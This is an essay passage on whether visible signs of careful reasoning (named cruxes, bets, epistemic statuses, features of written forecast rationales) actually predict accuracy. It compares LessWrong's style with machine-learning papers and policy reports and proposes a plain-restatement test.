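A sign of good reasoning that is easy to imitate can be informative for a while. Suppose that 60% of good reasoners and 20% of poor ones name their cruxes. Seeing someone do it then has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favor of good reasoning. If readers start to reward the habit and the share of poor reasoners who do it rises to 55%, while the share of good reasoners stays at 60%, the ratio falls to about 1.1.

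Bets are more expensive to fake, but they show less than people often think. Suppose a forecaster says an event is 70% likely and offers to bet $1,000 on it at even odds. If she privately thinks the chance is 40%, she expects to lose $200, so the offer is some evidence that she means what she says. But if she sincerely believes 70% and the true chance is 40%, she will make the same offer, expecting to win $400. Her offer therefore doesn't show whether her forecast is accurate. Only the results of many bets can show that, and forecasters have trouble finding enough bets to make.

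The stakes also have to be large enough to matter. In 2017, Yudkowsky bet Bryan Caplan that AI would kill everyone by 2030. Caplan paid him $100 up front, and Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives. Paying up front was a clever way to bet on an event after which nobody could collect. But $100 is so little that a public figure might accept a poor bet for the attention.

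Publishing one's errors is a better sign of rigor when they damage a conclusion the writer cares about. The AI Futures Project paid a critic for finding errors in its timelines model and later published a replacement that gave much later dates. Someone who lists only small mistakes, such as a wrong date or a broken link, loses almost nothing and may gain a reputation for honesty.

### Which written features go with accuracy

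Researchers have studied the short explanations that people attach to their forecasts in tournaments to test whether good forecasters write differently. *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales* (Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues, 2022) analyzed 27,507 explanations by 485 people recruited online, and another 69,263 from the Good Judgment Project. The researchers used software to detect features such as *comparison classes* (sets of similar past cases) and *dialectical complexity* (weighing considerations that point in different directions).

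Comparison classes had a correlation with accuracy of 0.18 in the first group and 0.32 in the second, and dialectical complexity had correlations of 0.20 and 0.28. Both predicted accuracy better than the length of the explanation did. Tentative words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" had a correlation of 0.17 in the first group but only 0.03 in the second, so sounding unsure is not a dependable sign of a good forecaster.

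In one year of the project, forecasters also ticked a box if they thought they had used a comparison class. Ticking the box correlated with accuracy at only 0.15, compared with 0.33 for the software's analysis of what they wrote. Claiming to use a good method was a much weaker sign of accuracy than visibly using it, and the same may be true of labels at the top of a forum post.

In a larger study, *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) listed 60 patterns of reasoning and predicted beforehand how each would relate to accuracy. A language model then scored 55,463 explanations from the Good Judgment Project from 0 to 2 on every pattern, and the researchers combined the 60 scores into one. The combined score correlated at 0.19 with the accuracy of single forecasts and at 0.51 with the accuracy of 1,770 forecasters' records over a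 season. If the measures follow a bell curve, then of two forecasters, the one with the better-scoring explanations would be more accurate about 67% of the time.

One of the best signs of accuracy was a probability that matched the written explanation, such as a low probability from someone who wrote that an event was very unlikely. Forecasters who oversimplified, expressed extreme confidence, or looked only for supporting evidence tended to make worse forecasts. The combined score mainly helped to spot weak forecasts and did little to separate good ones from the best. A forecaster's accuracy in the previous season predicted her accuracy better than anything in her writing did.

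The study offers little support for the habits most typical of LessWrong. The pattern closest to an epistemic status, stating a level of confidence for each part of an argument, appeared in fewer than 1% of explanations, so the researchers dropped it. Saying what would change a forecast had almost no connection with accuracy after they accounted for the other patterns. The habit may still be useful, since its purpose is partly to let others check whether a person changes her mind when she should.

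Human readers often judged the explanations less well than the language model did. The table compares the model's combined score with people's ratings of the same explanations in the Good Judgment Project and in a separate study whose questions resolved in 2025.

| What the scores had to predict | Number | Correlation for the language model's score | Correlation for human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
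| Good Judgment Project, single forecasts | 5,190 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| Good Judgment Project, forecasters | 141 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Later study, single forecasts | 42,809 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Later study, forecasters | 2,221 | 0.46 | 0.33 |

People did slightly better than the software on single forecasts in the later study, so its advantage is not universal. But in both studies they gave much higher ratings to longer explanations. In the Good Judgment Project, length correlated at 0.62 with their ratings and hardly at all with the accuracy of single forecasts. They also paid almost no attention to extreme confidence, one of the clearest warning signs. Readers of AI forecasts who trust their own sense of rigor may be making similar mistakes.

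### What happens when people know the score

The features may become less informative once people try to please a language model, which these forecasters were not doing. The Good Judgment Project's accountability experiment partly tests this, because some forecasters knew that the researchers would grade them on how well they followed the training course, which recommended comparison classes. Karvetski and colleagues report the average length of their explanations and their accuracy, measured in standard deviations above the average forecaster.

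| Group | Words per explanation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone, with training | 45.9 | 0.01 |
| Working alone, with training and graded on process | 61.9 | 0.00 |
| In teams, with training | 53.6 | 0.21 |
| In teams, with training and graded on process | 73.2 | 0.18 |

People graded on process wrote over a third more but were no more accurate. Their explanations scored a little higher for comparison classes, even after the researchers adjusted for length. So at least some of the apparent improvement in their reasoning came from better presentation.

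Imitation would be easier now. Scoring an explanation in the 2026 study cost less than one cent, so a forecaster could run drafts through the same software until one scored well. She could also ask a language model to add a comparison class and a counterargument. But some of these features are worth imitating. Someone who looks up how often similar events have happened still learns the answer, even if she does it only for a reward. Karvetski and colleagues found that a randomly assigned course in probability raised people's scores for statistical reasoning and use of facts, and earlier work had shown that such training improves accuracy.

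These explanations are very different from arguments about AI risk. Half of the explanations in the 2026 study had 35 words or fewer, and their writers had many other questions to answer. *The rationale shaped hole at the heart of forecasting* points out that tournaments typically have at least 30 questions, which makes it hard to spend ten hours on each. A feature that distinguishes careful from careless work in short notes may not do so in reports that each took a year.

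### Machine-learning papers and policy reports

Other groups that write about AI have equally recognizable styles. A machine-learning paper is expected to compare a new method with older ones on standard tests, and to remove parts of the method one at a time to see which matter. A policy report usually has an executive summary, many footnotes, and a list of recommendations. These conventions are useful too, since removing parts of a method can expose one that does nothing, and a summary helps an official who has only ten minutes to read.

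Both styles can also impress people without informing them. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018), Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt criticized "mathiness", their name for equations that make a paper look deep without making it clearer. For *The Nonsense Math Effect* (2012), Kimmo Eriksson showed 200 people with postgraduate degrees two research summaries, one of which included an irrelevant sentence with an equation. Readers tended to rate that summary higher, but those with degrees in mathematics, science, technology or medicine did not, which suggests that people trained in other fields are more vulnerable. A page of credences may impress a policymaker in the same way.

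Each style also keeps people out. A historian with a good argument about how states respond to new weapons would struggle to publish it at a machine-learning conference, and officials may not read the work of a forum writer with no institution behind her. Formal review doesn't guarantee a fair hearing. In 2014, the organizers of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had two committees judge the same 166 papers. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

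So the criticism of LessWrong's style also applies in some form to its rivals' styles, and replacing it with one of theirs would only change who benefits. Conferences and journals have the advantage that reviewers can require changes before publication, while on forums anyone can object in public within hours, as titotal did to the *AI 2027* model.

### Restating the argument

One way to see past a style is to restate an argument in plain words and check what is missing. Suppose a forum post says, "Epistemic status: fairly confident. I've updated a lot toward short timelines, and my main crux is generalization." This means the writer now expects powerful AI sooner than before, and would change her mind if AI turned out to be bad at something. The special terms make it easier to miss that she hasn't said when she expects it, what evidence moved her, or what AI would have to fail at.

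The second post says, "Epistemic status: two weekends with METR's data. My credence that AI will complete month-long software projects by the end of 2027 went from 30% to 55%, because task lengths grew twice as fast as I expected." A plain version would keep the amount of work, the date, both probabilities and the reason. The numbers stay because they are part of the claim. Greenblatt's promise to raise his estimate from 6% to about 15% if engineers became about three times as fast by June 2026 also passes, because it needs hardly any special terms.

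The test also works in reverse, by adding the style to an argument that lacks it. Thorstad's remark that a toddler could use more power, but would not therefore try to overthrow humanity, contains no credence or crux. If a reader finds it more convincing after someone adds "70% confident" and an epistemic status, she is responding to the style. So is an official who takes a forum post seriously only once it has footnotes and a think tank's logo.

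Researchers could test this charge, which now lacks evidence, with an experiment. They could collect arguments from forums, machine-learning papers and policy reports, have an editor rewrite each one in plain words at the same length, and ask members of each group to grade either the originals or the rewrites. If forum members graded the rewrites of their own community's arguments lower than the originals, and the rewrites of other people's arguments higher, then style had accounted for part of the original grades.

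The editor would have to resist filling gaps in the arguments while explaining them. Some technical terms also save space, and replacing "likelihood ratio" every time would make a long argument harder to follow. An argument can also make sense when restated in plain words and still be wrong. Cotra's assumption that better algorithms would make training about 30% more efficient each year was clear, but it was much too low.
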